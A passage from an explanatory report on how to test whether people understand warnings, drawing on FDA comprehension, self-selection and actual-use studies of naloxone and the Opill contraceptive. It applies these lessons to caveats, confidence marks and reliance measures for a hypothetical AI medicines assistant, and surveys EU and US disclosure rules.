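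Suppose 40 people wrongly think the medicines assistant's answer takes Leila's kidney disease into account. If 25 of them believe the assistant can see her medical records, the designers should add a sentence to the caveat saying that it can't. If another 10 never found the caveat, they should move it somewhere more noticeable. If the last 5 thought the interviewer had said that Leila typed in her condition, the designers should change the question, not the screen.

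### The rounds before the naloxone study

The naloxone researchers ran two smaller rounds before the main study. According to Oakes, they interviewed 36 people individually in the first round and revised the wording and pictures several times in response. The interview guide, FDA's *Project CONFER* (2016), includes the questions "Was anything on the label confusing?" and "Is there anything they could improve or make better?" Interviewers also asked participants to point to anything that confused them. Such questions can't measure comprehension, but they are an easy way to find obvious problems.

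The second round mainly tested the questionnaire. FDA's *Naloxone Pilot Label Comprehension Questionnaire to Optimize the Drug Facts Label* (2017) describes a plan to interview 27 adults to check the questions and help set the size of the main study. FDA's *Naloxone Label Comprehension Questionnaire to Optimize the Drug Facts Label* records that the researchers then added teenagers, and Oakes gives the total as 36. RTI International, one of the two firms that ran the research, says this round also helped refine the label.

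The FDA also changed its testing method. *FDA’s Cohen on OTC naloxone labeling study* (Oakes, 2020) is an interview with Barbara Cohen, who led the published study. She said the team added the talk-through because questions about invented people would not show whether participants understood the order of the emergency steps.

For the main study, the researchers turned away adults who had taken part in an earlier round within the past two years, because people who have already discussed a label with an interviewer know what to look for. FDA reviewers applied the same principle to Opill when they left the women with a history of breast cancer out of the comprehension results. Those women had decided whether the pill was suitable for them before they answered the comprehension questions.

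### Changes after the final test

A redesign can solve one problem and cause another, so the new version needs its own test. Emergent BioSolutions, the maker of the naloxone spray Narcan, used the FDA's tested wording for four of the five emergency steps and wrote its own instructions for giving the spray. People in the naloxone study had read all five steps on a single sheet of paper, but Emergent put steps 1 and 2 on the side panel of a carton and steps 3 to 5 on the back.

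The company then asked 71 people to use the carton to treat a manikin. Several turned to the back panel and started with step 3, calling 911, without checking the person or giving a dose. The words had worked on a sheet of paper, but on the carton people didn't know where to begin.

Emergent responded by moving steps 1 and 2 to the back and steps 3 to 5 to the side, but did not plan to test the new arrangement. The FDA worried that people would now miss the later steps. One participant had already spent 50 seconds reading the wrong panel after giving the first dose correctly. The agency asked its advisers to consider putting all five steps on the back, and noted that design changes made after such a test should normally be tested too.

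Opill's label also changed after its comprehension study. Version F told people with "unexplained vaginal bleeding" between periods to ask a doctor first. Early results suggested that people had trouble with that phrase, so in version G the company dropped "unexplained" and added "and you have not already talked to a doctor". That wording also missed its pass mark. In version H, which it submitted for approval, the company restored "unexplained" and kept the new words, a combination the comprehension study had not tested. The company had also revised the leaflet inside the package since testing it in 2017, and FDA reviewers thought the old scores were of limited use for judging the new one.

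An addition can affect messages the designers never meant to change. *Testing of Candidate Icons to Identify Acetaminophen-Containing Medicines* reports an experiment with symbols for acetaminophen, the painkiller also known as paracetamol. The designers had developed the symbols through almost 200 interviews. One version of a non-prescription label had a symbol next to acetaminophen in the list of ingredients. Another version also had the symbol beside the warning not to combine the drug with other medicines containing it.

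With the second symbol, 14.5% of responses mentioned avoiding such combinations, up from 5.5%. But people with limited literacy rated the label less effective at conveying its main message, that the medicine contained acetaminophen. Their average rating fell from 6.33 to 4.97 out of 7. The share of their responses that correctly identified the ingredient was 63.3% with one symbol and 61.1% with two, so the second symbol may have made the message seem less clear without making people misunderstand it. However, only 43 of the 300 participants had limited literacy, and they were divided among three labels, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in comprehension. Designers who add a warning to the medicines assistant should retest every main message on the screen and analyze weak readers' results separately.

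### Why the best of ten versions looks better than it is

Trying many versions is a good way to find a clear one, but the best-scoring version's result will usually be higher than the share of users who would actually understand it. Suppose designers write ten versions of a caveat and test each on a different group of 50 people. Suppose also that the versions are equally clear, and 85% of users would understand each one. By chance, some versions will score above 85% and others below. The highest of the ten scores will be about 92% on average. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the ten versions will reach 90%, compared with a 22% chance for a single version.

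If the designers report only the winner, they will seem to have improved the caveat by seven points, although all ten versions are equally clear. When some versions really are clearer, choosing the highest scorer is still sensible, but its score is inflated because it won partly by luck, and that luck won't carry over to new readers.

The remedy is to freeze the chosen version and test it once on a fresh sample. If the true rate is 85%, the new score will be about 85% on average, however many versions the designers tried before. They should set the questions, scoring rules and pass mark before this test begins.

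Repeating the final test makes a lucky pass more likely. If a company tests ten versions that are only just at the pass mark, each with at most a 2.5% chance of passing, its chance of getting at least one pass to submit can reach 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Companies should therefore disclose every final test, including failures. To allow up to three attempts, they can divide the 2.5% by three and use a 98.3% confidence interval each time. This makes each attempt harder to pass but keeps the overall chance of a lucky pass below 2.5%.

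### When the system writes the text

Designers can easily keep the wording of a printed label fixed, or that of a caveat they wrote themselves. When a language model writes the caveat, the wording can vary with the question, the language and the model version, and even between two runs of the same question. Testing one screenshot therefore doesn't show how well people understand the other wordings the model produces.

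Testers therefore need to sample answers as well as people. For the medicines assistant, they could collect questions from early users and add more about dangerous combinations. They would run each question several times, record the model version, and choose answers at random. An answer that lacks a required caveat fails without anyone having to read it. Each language needs its own sample of answers and readers.

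Suppose the testers recruit 600 people to read one answer each. They could show everyone a different answer or have several people read each one. If several people read each answer, the usual confidence interval is too narrow because it treats the 600 responses as independent. Many readers of an answer with a confusing caveat will make the same mistake, so each additional reader of that answer adds less information than the first.

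Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people who read each answer, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar results are among people who read the same answer. It is 0 if their results are no more alike than those of people who read different answers, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Dividing the total number of people by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would give the same amount of information.

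If ρ is 0.1 and 94% of the 600 people understand the caveat, the results are:

| Answers sampled | Readers per answer | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 92% |
| 60 | 10 | 1.9 | 316 | 91% |
| 20 | 30 | 3.9 | 154 | 89% |

With a pass mark of 90%, the caveat would pass in the first two designs and fail in the third. The usual interval would give a lower bound of 92% in all three.

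The first design gives the most precise estimate, but with one reader per answer, testers can't tell a confusing answer from a careless reader. Sixty answers with ten readers each is a reasonable compromise. If nine of the ten people who read an answer misunderstand it, the answer is probably confusing. Designers need to look at each such answer, because a 94% average could include a few badly worded answers about blood thinners. If each person reads several answers, mistakes will cluster by person as well as by answer, and the analysis has to allow for both.

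Designers can avoid much of this work by writing the most important caveats themselves and having the software insert them unchanged. They would still need to check that the text the model writes around a caveat doesn't contradict it.

### Which changes should trigger a retest

In its review of Narcan, the FDA warned that changes to formatting, layout, text size and colour could all affect how people carry out critical steps. An AI product can change in these ways too, and also when a company replaces the model. As Sharma and colleagues found, a newer model may give far fewer medical disclaimers than the one before it. The designers of the medicines assistant could agree on rules like these before release:

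| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording for a primary message, or a new warning beside it | Comprehension test of all primary messages on new people |
| A caveat moves, shrinks, changes colour or goes behind a button | Test of whether people notice it, then the comprehension test |
| New model, or new instructions to the model | Accuracy check of the confidence marks and a fresh sample of answers; comprehension test if the wording has changed materially |
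| New language | Separate comprehension test with readers of that language |
| New subject or group of users, such as doses for children | New list of messages, then a full test |
| Correction of a spelling mistake that doesn't affect the meaning | Nothing |

AI companies update their products far more often than drug companies change their labels. If every update required interviews with 620 people, AI companies might put off useful improvements, including safety fixes. Checking a sample of answers first would keep the cost down, because many updates will leave the important text unchanged. Companies could also release an urgent fix before testing it, as long as they set a deadline for the test. Because many small changes can add up to a large one, companies should compare each new version with the last one tested with people, not just the previous one.

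### Language models as stand-in readers

A company could also use a language model to simulate readers. This would let it test a thousand versions of a caveat overnight, and it might find a contradiction, such as the one between Opill's two cancer warnings, before recruiting participants.

But a fluent model that knows medicine well may not make the mistakes that people make. Simulated readers could also approve a word that real readers interpret differently. In the study by Petridis and colleagues, for example, models gave "possible" a higher probability than people did.

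A language model may imitate a person poorly even when given a detailed description of them. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) reports 19 studies in which models used extensive information about individual members of an American survey panel to imitate them. The correlation between the models' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2, and the imitations were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. This pattern is a bad sign for a method that depends on imitating weak readers, though the studies didn't test warning labels and newer models may do better.

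Simulated readers are still useful for suggesting possible misreadings, which testers can add to their scoring lists, and for discarding the worst drafts. Before relying on them for more, a company should check whether they predict the mistakes people made in earlier tests of the same messages. Simulated readers also make the best-of-ten problem worse. The draft that scores best out of a thousand may be the one that best suits how the model interprets text, so the final test has to use people.

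### When no wording works

Some messages may stay below the pass mark however often designers rewrite them. When this happens with a drug label in the US, an FDA rule in force since May 2025 allows the company to sell the drug without a prescription under an "additional condition for nonprescription use", such as requiring buyers to complete an online questionnaire first. The company must show that labelling alone isn't enough to ensure that people choose or use the drug correctly, and that they do so when the condition is added. It must also report failures of the condition to the FDA.

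Nissen and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in a trial called TACTiC. The 1,196 participants entered their cholesterol level, blood pressure, medical history and medicines into a web application, which showed whether they could use the drug, should ask a doctor, or should not use it. The first result matched a clinician's assessment for 90.7% of participants, and their eventual use of the drug matched it for 98.1%.

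In the lovastatin study, people had to apply the label's criteria themselves, and almost nobody applied them all correctly. The two trials measured success differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but with the questionnaire, people only had to supply facts about themselves, and the software did the hardest part, which was applying the criteria. The questionnaire trial is weaker evidence about people with limited literacy, who made up only about 4% of its participants.

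The medicines assistant could have a similar condition. Before answering any question about ibuprofen, it would ask whether the user had kidney disease, was pregnant or took certain other medicines. Fixed rules, not the language model, would then decide whether to show an answer or send the user to a pharmacist. Designers can check fixed rules exhaustively, but a model that usually asks about kidney disease may sometimes fail to ask.

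In the earlier example, 100 of the 50,000 people who didn't mention their kidney disease needed hospital treatment if 10% misunderstood the caveat. Suppose the assistant asks about kidney disease, 97% of the 50,000 report it, and the assistant sends them to a pharmacist. The other 1,500 would still see an answer with the caveat. If 10% of them misunderstood it, 3 would need hospital treatment. The people who answer the question wrongly may also be the ones who misunderstand the caveat, but even if all 1,500 misunderstood it, 30 would need hospital treatment.

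The questions also need comprehension tests, because someone whose doctor calls the condition "reduced renal function" may not realise that it counts as kidney disease. People may also go back and change an answer to unlock the advice, or get tired of the questions and turn to a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't ask them. The designers can record how often users change their answers or give up, and have pharmacists interview a sample of users to check what they entered. If too many people with kidney disease are still given the advice, the assistant should stop answering questions about ibuprofen and refer everyone who asks to a pharmacist.

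## Checking whether understanding changes what people do

Opill, the first daily contraceptive pill that Americans can buy without a prescription, was tested in comprehension, self-selection and actual use studies. The results look very different across these studies, and the company and the FDA disagreed about how to count many of them.

The pill contains norgestrel, a synthetic hormone that could make some breast cancers grow or return, so women who have ever had breast cancer should not use it. People also have to take it at about the same time every day for it to prevent pregnancy reliably.

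### Two counts of the same comprehension study

By the FDA's count, seven of the 14 primary messages on Opill's label missed the 90% pass mark. Grindlay and colleagues, who published the company's results, reported that five missed it.

The two counts cover different people. Grindlay and colleagues included all 703 people interviewed, some of whom came from a group made up mainly of women with a history of breast cancer. The FDA counted only the 477 people who were new to the label.

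The FDA also scored some answers more strictly than the company did. The company found that 93% of people understood the warning about unexplained bleeding between periods, with a lower confidence bound of 90%, right at the pass mark. FDA reviewers reread the answers, found that some people had confused this warning with other advice about bleeding, and reduced the rate to 86% and the lower bound to 83%. The breast cancer warning fell short of the pass mark by both counts, at 84% by the FDA's and 88% by the company's.

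The FDA and the company also disagreed about which messages needed a pass mark. The FDA had told the company to make "Opill is not an emergency contraceptive" a primary message, but the company made it secondary. Only 76% of people understood this message, and among those with limited literacy the figure was 56%.

People understood the daily routine much better. Almost everyone knew to take one tablet every day (99%) and to take it at the same time each day (98%).

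### Women with a history of breast cancer

In a separate test, 206 women who had had breast cancer read the label and said whether Opill was okay for them to use. In its briefing, *Opill (Norgestrel 0.075 mg Tablets) for Rx-to-OTC Switch* (2023), the company, HRA Pharma, counted 200 of them (97%) as making a correct decision. The FDA counted 195 (95%), with a lower bound of 91%, so the test passed by either count.

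The dispute was about five women. One said the pill was okay for her because her doctor had told her she could use hormonal contraception. A panel of three doctors hired by the company accepted this by a majority vote, but the FDA did not, because she would be overriding the label without supervision. The other four said they would need to ask a doctor. The company counted this as declining the pill, but the FDA counted it as choosing the pill, because "do not use" is an absolute instruction and a woman who couldn't easily reach a doctor might start taking the pill in the meantime. The FDA's decision on these four seems harsh, since a woman who does ask will probably be told not to take it.

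In a stricter analysis, FDA reviewers also counted as wrong the answers of four more women, who had declined the pill for reasons unrelated to their cancer. This lowered the rate to 93% and the lower bound to 88%, which is below the pass mark. The result therefore depends on whether a woman needs the right reason as well as the right decision.

This helps explain why the women did better than people in the comprehension study. A woman deciding for herself could succeed by saying no, while people answering about an invented woman also had to find the right line on the label. Many of the women probably already knew that hormones were risky for them. They were also unusually well educated: more than three-quarters had a college degree, and only 10 of the 206 (5%) had limited literacy. Even if all ten had declined the pill, the lower bound for that group would be 69%, so the test provides almost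 no evidence about weak readers.

Education didn't guarantee understanding either. One woman with normal literacy said the pill was okay for her because "it's for people who ever had breast cancer". She had apparently found the right line but missed the words "do not use" above it.

### The self-selection table

The FDA's 2013 guidance sorts the people in a self-selection study into four groups:

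| | Product is suitable for them | Product is not suitable for them |
|---|---|---|
| They say it is okay for them to use | A: correct | B: incorrect |
| They say it is not | C: incorrect | D: correct |

When the main worry is that the wrong people will take a drug, the most useful measure is

D/(B + D)

which is the share of unsuitable people who correctly decline. In one passage of its Opill briefing, the FDA describes this ratio the wrong way round, as the share who incorrectly choose the product. That share is B/(B + D). The FDA's calculations use the correct meaning.

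Before the actual use study, 1,772 people read an earlier version of the label and made this decision. The company reported that 66 of 78 unsuitable people declined (85%). The FDA put it at 25 of 92 (27%). The FDA's account of its corrections makes it possible to reconstruct how one figure became the other:

| Stage | A | B | C | D | D/(B + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's count | 1,168 | 12 | 526 | 66 | 85% |
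| After the FDA disregarded decisions not to buy | 1,496 | 38 | 198 | 40 | 51% |
| After the FDA reviewed 45 people individually | 1,483 | 67 | 197 | 25 | 27% |

The biggest change came from a question about buying. Interviewers first asked whether Opill was okay for the person to use, then whether they wanted to buy it. If someone said yes to the first question and no to the second, HRA Pharma usually counted them as declining. The company argued that many people hear the first question as asking whether the product appeals to them in general, and that the offer to buy makes them think properly about their own case. The FDA replied that people decline to buy for reasons unrelated to their health, since some already had a contraceptive or didn't need one at the moment. The FDA has the better argument as far as the label is concerned, because a woman who wrongly thinks the pill is safe for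 her may well buy it next year.

The reviewers then read the records of 45 people with a history of cancer, unexplained bleeding or liver disease. They reclassified 16 of them from declining to choosing, and 14 from suitable to unsuitable.

The company's panel of doctors had also raised its count. According to HRA Pharma, 36 people chose the pill although the label advised against it, and the panel judged the pill acceptable for 24 of them. Without the panel, the company's rate would have been 66 out of 102, or 65%. The doctors reviewed only people who had chosen the pill, so their decisions could only improve the result. In its guidance, the FDA allows companies to excuse some mistakes, such as a 54-year-old choosing a drug for people aged 55 and over because her birthday is next month, but asks them to define such exceptions before the study.

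The FDA's 27% is probably too low. In the individual review, its reviewers gave credit to several people who had said the pill was okay but then refused to buy it until they had asked a doctor. The reviewers didn't give the same credit to anyone else who refused to buy, including 26 unsuitable people. Even if all 26 had meant to decline, the rate would be only 51 out of 92, or 55%.

Those 26 people also had none of the three conditions that worried the reviewers most. They were unsuitable for other reasons, such as being male, allergic to an ingredient, pregnant or unable to become pregnant. A contraceptive has no benefit for a woman who can't become pregnant, but it poses little danger to her. Her mistake still has the same weight in D/(B + D) as a cancer patient's, so companies should report the ratio separately for each reason that makes people unsuitable.

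Of the 25 people with unexplained bleeding who hadn't spoken to a doctor about it, 17 said the pill was okay for them. One said, "I don't really look at the label." Another had never asked her doctor about her spotting "because it's normal to me". She might have correctly answered a question about an invented woman with unexplained bleeding, because the difficulty was recognising that the description fitted her. Only two of the 1,772 people had had breast cancer, and both said the pill was okay for them. That is worrying, but two people are too few to compare with the 195 of 206 in the targeted test.

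The choice of measure matters as much as the coding. In the FDA's final figures, 96% of the people who chose the pill were suitable, which is A/(A + B), and 85% of everyone made the right decision. Unsuitable people were only 5% of the sample, so their mistakes barely affect either figure. If nobody had followed the warning and all 92 people had chosen the pill, a company could still truthfully report that 94% of those who chose it were suitable.

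### What people did at home

The 883 people in the actual use study recorded their tablets in an electronic diary. The FDA found that 261 of them (30%) had recorded more tablets than they had received.

The diary made over-reporting easy because participants could fill in up to ten days at once, and they were paid for every day they completed, whether or not they had taken a tablet. HRA Pharma thought honest mistakes were plausible for the 89 people whose totals were at most 20% too high, and deliberate over-reporting was more likely for those with larger excesses. FDA reviewers considered the payments a speculative explanation. Limited literacy was more common among the over-reporters than the others (20% vs. 11%), so some may have misunderstood the diary or the directions for taking the pill.

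The FDA recalculated the results in two ways, first leaving out the over-reporters and then counting everything they had recorded as incorrect:

| Measure | Company | Over-reporters left out | Over-reporters counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which people took a tablet | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| People who took a tablet on at least 85% of days | 85% | 83% | 59% |
| Tablets taken on time | 96% | 95% | 64% |

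The first two columns assume that the other diaries were accurate. That is doubtful, because 39% of the remaining participants recorded more than one tablet on at least one day, according to *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023), which gives the FDA's reasons for approving the pill. The last column assumes that over-reporters never took the pill correctly, which is equally unlikely. The true figures are probably in between, but the study can't narrow the range.

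The gap between understanding and behaviour is clearest for a different instruction. Opill takes two days to start working, so new users should use a condom or another barrier method if they have sex in that time. In the comprehension study, 87% of people understood this. In the actual use study, the company reported that 543 of 681 people (80%) had followed the instruction. But 490 of those 543 had not had sex in those two days. Of the 191 people who did have sex, only 53 (28%) reported using a barrier method every time.

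Some of the other 138 may still have had protection from an earlier contraceptive. They had also read the older label, which gave the instruction only once. Neither seems likely to explain a difference of almost 60 points. People may have understood the instruction but forgotten it, decided to take the risk, or been unable to persuade a partner.

The company and the FDA also disagreed about what counted as following advice to speak to a professional. Opill's label tells people taking medicines that can interact with it to talk to a doctor or pharmacist first. Twenty people in the study were taking such medicines. The company counted 19 of them as having acted correctly or acceptably, while the FDA counted two. The company gave credit for speaking to a health professional at any time during the study, even about something else.

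### Why the FDA approved the pill

In May 2023, the FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously that the benefits of selling Opill without a prescription outweighed the risks. According to Murry, they mostly relied on their own clinical or scientific experience and on the need for better contraception, and expressed little concern about the problems in the consumer studies.

Murry called the improbable diaries the hardest part of the decision. The argument for approval depended on what people would use otherwise. An estimate that excluded the over-reporters was that about 4.4 in 100 women would become pregnant in a year of using Opill (confidence interval 1.9 to 8.8). Murry expected the figure in ordinary use to be around 7 or somewhat higher. For condoms and spermicides, the main alternatives without a prescription, the figure is between 14 and 28. When they joined the study, 35% of participants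 were using no contraception, and about 85 in 100 women using none would become pregnant within a year. Opill could therefore prevent many pregnancies even if people often took it late.

The breast cancer warning mattered less in this comparison because the disease is rare in young women. Most of the women in the targeted test who wrongly chose the pill also saw a doctor at least twice a year. Murry still expected that a few women with breast cancer would take the pill and that some of them might be harmed.

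Because of the comprehension results, the company agreed to add a reminder about condoms to the blister pack, where people see it when they notice a missed tablet, and to state on the front of the box that Opill is not an emergency contraceptive. Murry's memorandum describes comprehension of almost all the important messages as very good, which is generous given that half of the primary messages had missed their pass marks. The FDA's decision is easier to defend. It could accept poor evidence about behaviour because the drug is so safe that even careless use was likely to be better than the alternatives.

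### The same table for AI answers

For an AI system, the columns of the self-selection table become right and wrong answers, and the rows become whether the user follows them:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User follows it | A: appropriate reliance | B: over-reliance |
| User does not follow it | C: under-reliance | D: appropriate rejection |

D/(B + D) is now the share of wrong answers that users reject. Suppose the medicines assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 850 are right. Its users follow 800 of the right answers and 120 of the wrong ones. They act correctly 83% of the time, and 87% of the answers they follow are right. But they reject only 30 of the 150 wrong answers, or 20%. If they ignored every warning and followed every answer, their overall rate of correct action would rise to 85%, even though they would reject none of the wrong answers.

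A user who rejects every answer scores 100% on D/(B + D), the share of wrong answers that users reject, so testers also need A/(A + C), the share of right answers that users follow. The Opill company left group C out of its main measure because a woman who turns down a suitable pill comes to no harm from the drug. With an AI system, people in group C can come to harm, for example by ignoring correct advice to go to hospital.

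Studies should record checking an answer separately from following or rejecting it. Sam can't tell from an "85% confident" mark whether his particular answer is wrong, so the sensible response is often to ask a pharmacist before acting. The designers should decide in advance how to score checking, or they will have the same argument that the FDA and HRA Pharma had over the four women who wanted to ask a doctor. If a combination of medicines is dangerous, checking before taking anything should count as correct.

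People can agree with an answer without relying on it. Someone who already knew that ibuprofen was unsuitable would have avoided it without the assistant. Testers can detect this by asking people to decide before they see the answer, or by including a group that never sees it.

### Whether confidence marks, caveats and explanations improve reliance

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence displays with 272 Americans. Participants read short profiles of people and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000. After ten practice profiles, they judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI system was wrong about 8 of the 40.

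People without AI help were right 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for those who saw the AI's prediction and 79.6% for those who also knew that it was right 80% of the time. Neither was a reliable improvement. People who saw the AI's confidence in each prediction were right 82.5% of the time, and those who saw its accuracy on similar people were right 81.5% of the time. Both groups did reliably better than people without AI, but only slightly better than the 80% they would have got right by always following the AI.

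The researchers had chosen the profiles so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a low figure and half with a high one. People who saw either kind of figure were less likely to follow the mistakes with low figures, and more likely to follow those with high figures, than people who saw only the prediction. The figures therefore moved some wrong answers from B to D and others from D to B. Whether such a display helps overall depends on the system's calibration, specifically how often it gives high confidence to wrong answers, rather than on the wording.

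Cau and Spano found a similar pattern in their experiment with loan applications. High AI confidence made people rely on the AI more and reduced their mental effort. That saves time when the confidence is deserved, but people then think least about the mistakes the AI makes most confidently. Explanations of what would have changed the result made people more accurate than the other forms of AI help did, but explanations that listed the features behind a decision did not.

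The evidence on caveats is weaker. Kim and colleagues tested hedges, and Bo and colleagues tested a reminder. Both improved some decisions, but neither experiment shows that a caveat helps because people understand it.

In all of these studies, the researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance. In an ordinary conversation, the answer also depends on what the user types. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios. They had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever source they liked.

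Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the group without them. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may respond with better questions. But much of the drop came from the conversations, in which users often left out important details and did not always adopt the models' correct suggestions.

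Neither a test of the model's accuracy nor a test with a frozen screen would have detected this. Users who understand that the medicines assistant has only the information they type have a reason to type more. The designers should therefore check whether people who pass the comprehension test on that caveat also give the assistant fuller information.

### Measuring understanding and reliance in the same people

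Few studies seem to score both understanding and behaviour in the same people. Behzad and colleagues recorded what participants did and asked whether they were confident that they knew how the AI made its suggestions. Groups that behaved differently did not reliably differ in their ratings, but self-ratings are a poor measure of comprehension. Kim and colleagues asked people how they interpreted the AI's hedges, but the hedges were random, so no interpretation was correct.

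Opill's maker did test both comprehension and behaviour in the women with a history of breast cancer. The women decided whether the pill was suitable for them before they answered the comprehension questions. That order may have raised their comprehension scores, but asking the questions first would have been worse, because they would have drawn the women's attention to the warning just before they decided. Testers who need both results from the same people should observe behaviour first and treat the comprehension scores as slightly too high.

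For the medicines assistant, researchers could ask participants to advise a series of invented customers, include some wrong answers from the assistant, and record which answers participants check. Suppose 60% of participants turn out to understand the confidence mark, and they checked 60% of the wrong answers while the others checked 30%. This wouldn't prove that understanding the mark made people check more, because careful people may be more likely both to understand the mark and to check answers.

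Testing a second group with clearer wording can help show whether understanding causes people to check. With the original wording, people checked 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30%, or 48% of the wrong answers. If clearer wording raises comprehension to 80%, and understanding is the cause, the figure should rise to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. If it stays at 48%, the clearer wording has improved only the comprehension score. Detecting a difference of six points would take a large study, so this is worth doing only for the most dangerous messages.

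### Whether to test behaviour alone

One argument for testing only behaviour is that harm comes from what people do, which comprehension doesn't reliably predict. Most people understood Opill's condom instruction, but few of those who needed to follow it did. The "what would have changed the result" explanations improved decisions even though people found them hard to understand. A company that measured only comprehension would have been too optimistic about the condom instruction and might have rejected the explanations. AI companies can also observe behaviour more easily than drug makers can, because their systems record whether a user opened a source or asked a further question.

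But behaviour is hard to measure. The Opill diaries produced adherence figures from 59% to 85% for the same people. An AI company's records show what happens on the screen more reliably than a diary does, but they don't show whether Sam bought the ibuprofen. Dangerous cases are also rare in ordinary use. HRA Pharma puts the prevalence of breast cancer among American women of reproductive age at 0.25%, so a general study would need about 80,000 women to include as many of these cases as the targeted test did. A comprehension test can present the dangerous case to every participant.

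People can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. The four women who turned down Opill for reasons unrelated to their cancer made the right decision, but they might decide differently if those reasons no longer applied. Similarly, a user who rejects the assistant's wrong answer because they distrust all AI will probably reject the next right answer too.

The most practical reason to keep the comprehension test is that behaviour alone rarely shows what to fix. If users follow too many wrong answers about blood thinners, they may not have noticed the confidence mark, may think it means a pharmacist has already checked the answer, or may understand it but have no pharmacy open nearby. The first problem needs a different layout and the second needs different wording. Changing the mark won't solve the third, so the assistant would do better to give the number of an out-of-hours pharmacist.

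## Deciding what evidence to require before release

In the United States, studies of consumers are usually "the key evidence" that people can use a non-prescription drug safely with only the label to guide them, according to the FDA's Opill briefing. Laws also require AI companies to tell users certain things, but they rarely require evidence that users understand what they are told.

### What the law requires now

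In the European Union, the main rule for chatbots is Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and the information must be "clear and distinguishable". According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "clear" means noticeable, accessible and easy to understand. A notice only in the terms of use doesn't qualify, because people can easily miss it.

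One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, including health advice and conversations with people with lower literacy, but it also warns that too many notices cause "banner blindness". Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

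Article 50 doesn't require companies to test whether a disclosure is easy to notice and understand, though testers could measure both. It comes closest to requiring a test in its exception for obvious cases, where a company has to demonstrate that an average member of its likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells companies to expect less awareness from that average person if the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, much as American drug rules count "individuals of low comprehension" as ordinary buyers. A comprehension test would be a natural way to demonstrate obviousness, but the guidelines only list factors to consider, such as how human the system sounds.

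Even if Sam understood this notice perfectly, it would do little to protect him. He would know that he was talking to a machine, but not how often it was wrong or what it didn't know about him. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to a machine even without a label.

The AI Act has more demanding rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these systems must come with instructions that are "comprehensible to deployers", meaning the organisations and professionals who use them. Someone asking a chatbot about their own headache is not a deployer, so the rule doesn't require instructions that they can understand.

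The European Commission's *Article 14*, the corresponding page on human oversight, covers the people who supervise a high-risk system. The company must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Neither article specifies a test. A company could therefore argue that supplying a good manual is enough, even if a supervisor misreads every confidence score. An authority could reply that the manual has not enabled that supervisor to interpret the scores, but without a test it would struggle to show that the supervisor was misreading them.

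These two articles don't apply yet. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set these dates, attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

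The same regulation also weakened companies' duty on AI literacy. They used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it, and now they only have to take measures to support its development. The European Union reasoned that the stricter duty didn't suit every company and was especially burdensome for small ones. A company can now comply by offering a training course, even if nobody learns from it.

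The US FDA regulates some health software as medical devices. In January 2026 guidance, it wrote that software meets the legal definition of a device if it supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers. An assistant that advises Sam to choose a different painkiller would probably qualify. The agency might still not review it before release, because it chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some low-risk software.

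Software for health professionals can fall outside the definition of a medical device if those professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, among other conditions. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the software, with enough detail for the intended professional to understand it. The agency doesn't accept this for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review. A customer at a pharmacy counter may have just as little time and much less knowledge. That is a good reason not to treat a "Why this answer" panel as a safeguard until someone has tested it.

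For medical devices, the closest equivalent to a label comprehension study is human factors testing. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends watching at least 15 people from each user group perform the tasks in which mistakes are most likely to cause serious harm. Testers can also ask questions to check that people know essential information. Manufacturers investigate the cause of each mistake, and the guidance sets no minimum success rate.

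Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If 10% of users would make a certain mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. But 15 people are too few to establish a comprehension rate, because even if all of them understand a message, the lower confidence bound on that rate is only 78%.

Some American states have disclosure laws similar to Article 50. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must display a clear and conspicuous notice that it is AI. The company must also remind users it knows are minors at least every three hours. Another California law, AB 3030, requires clinics that send patients AI-written clinical messages to disclose this and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional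 has reviewed the message. Neither law requires testing whether people understand the notice.

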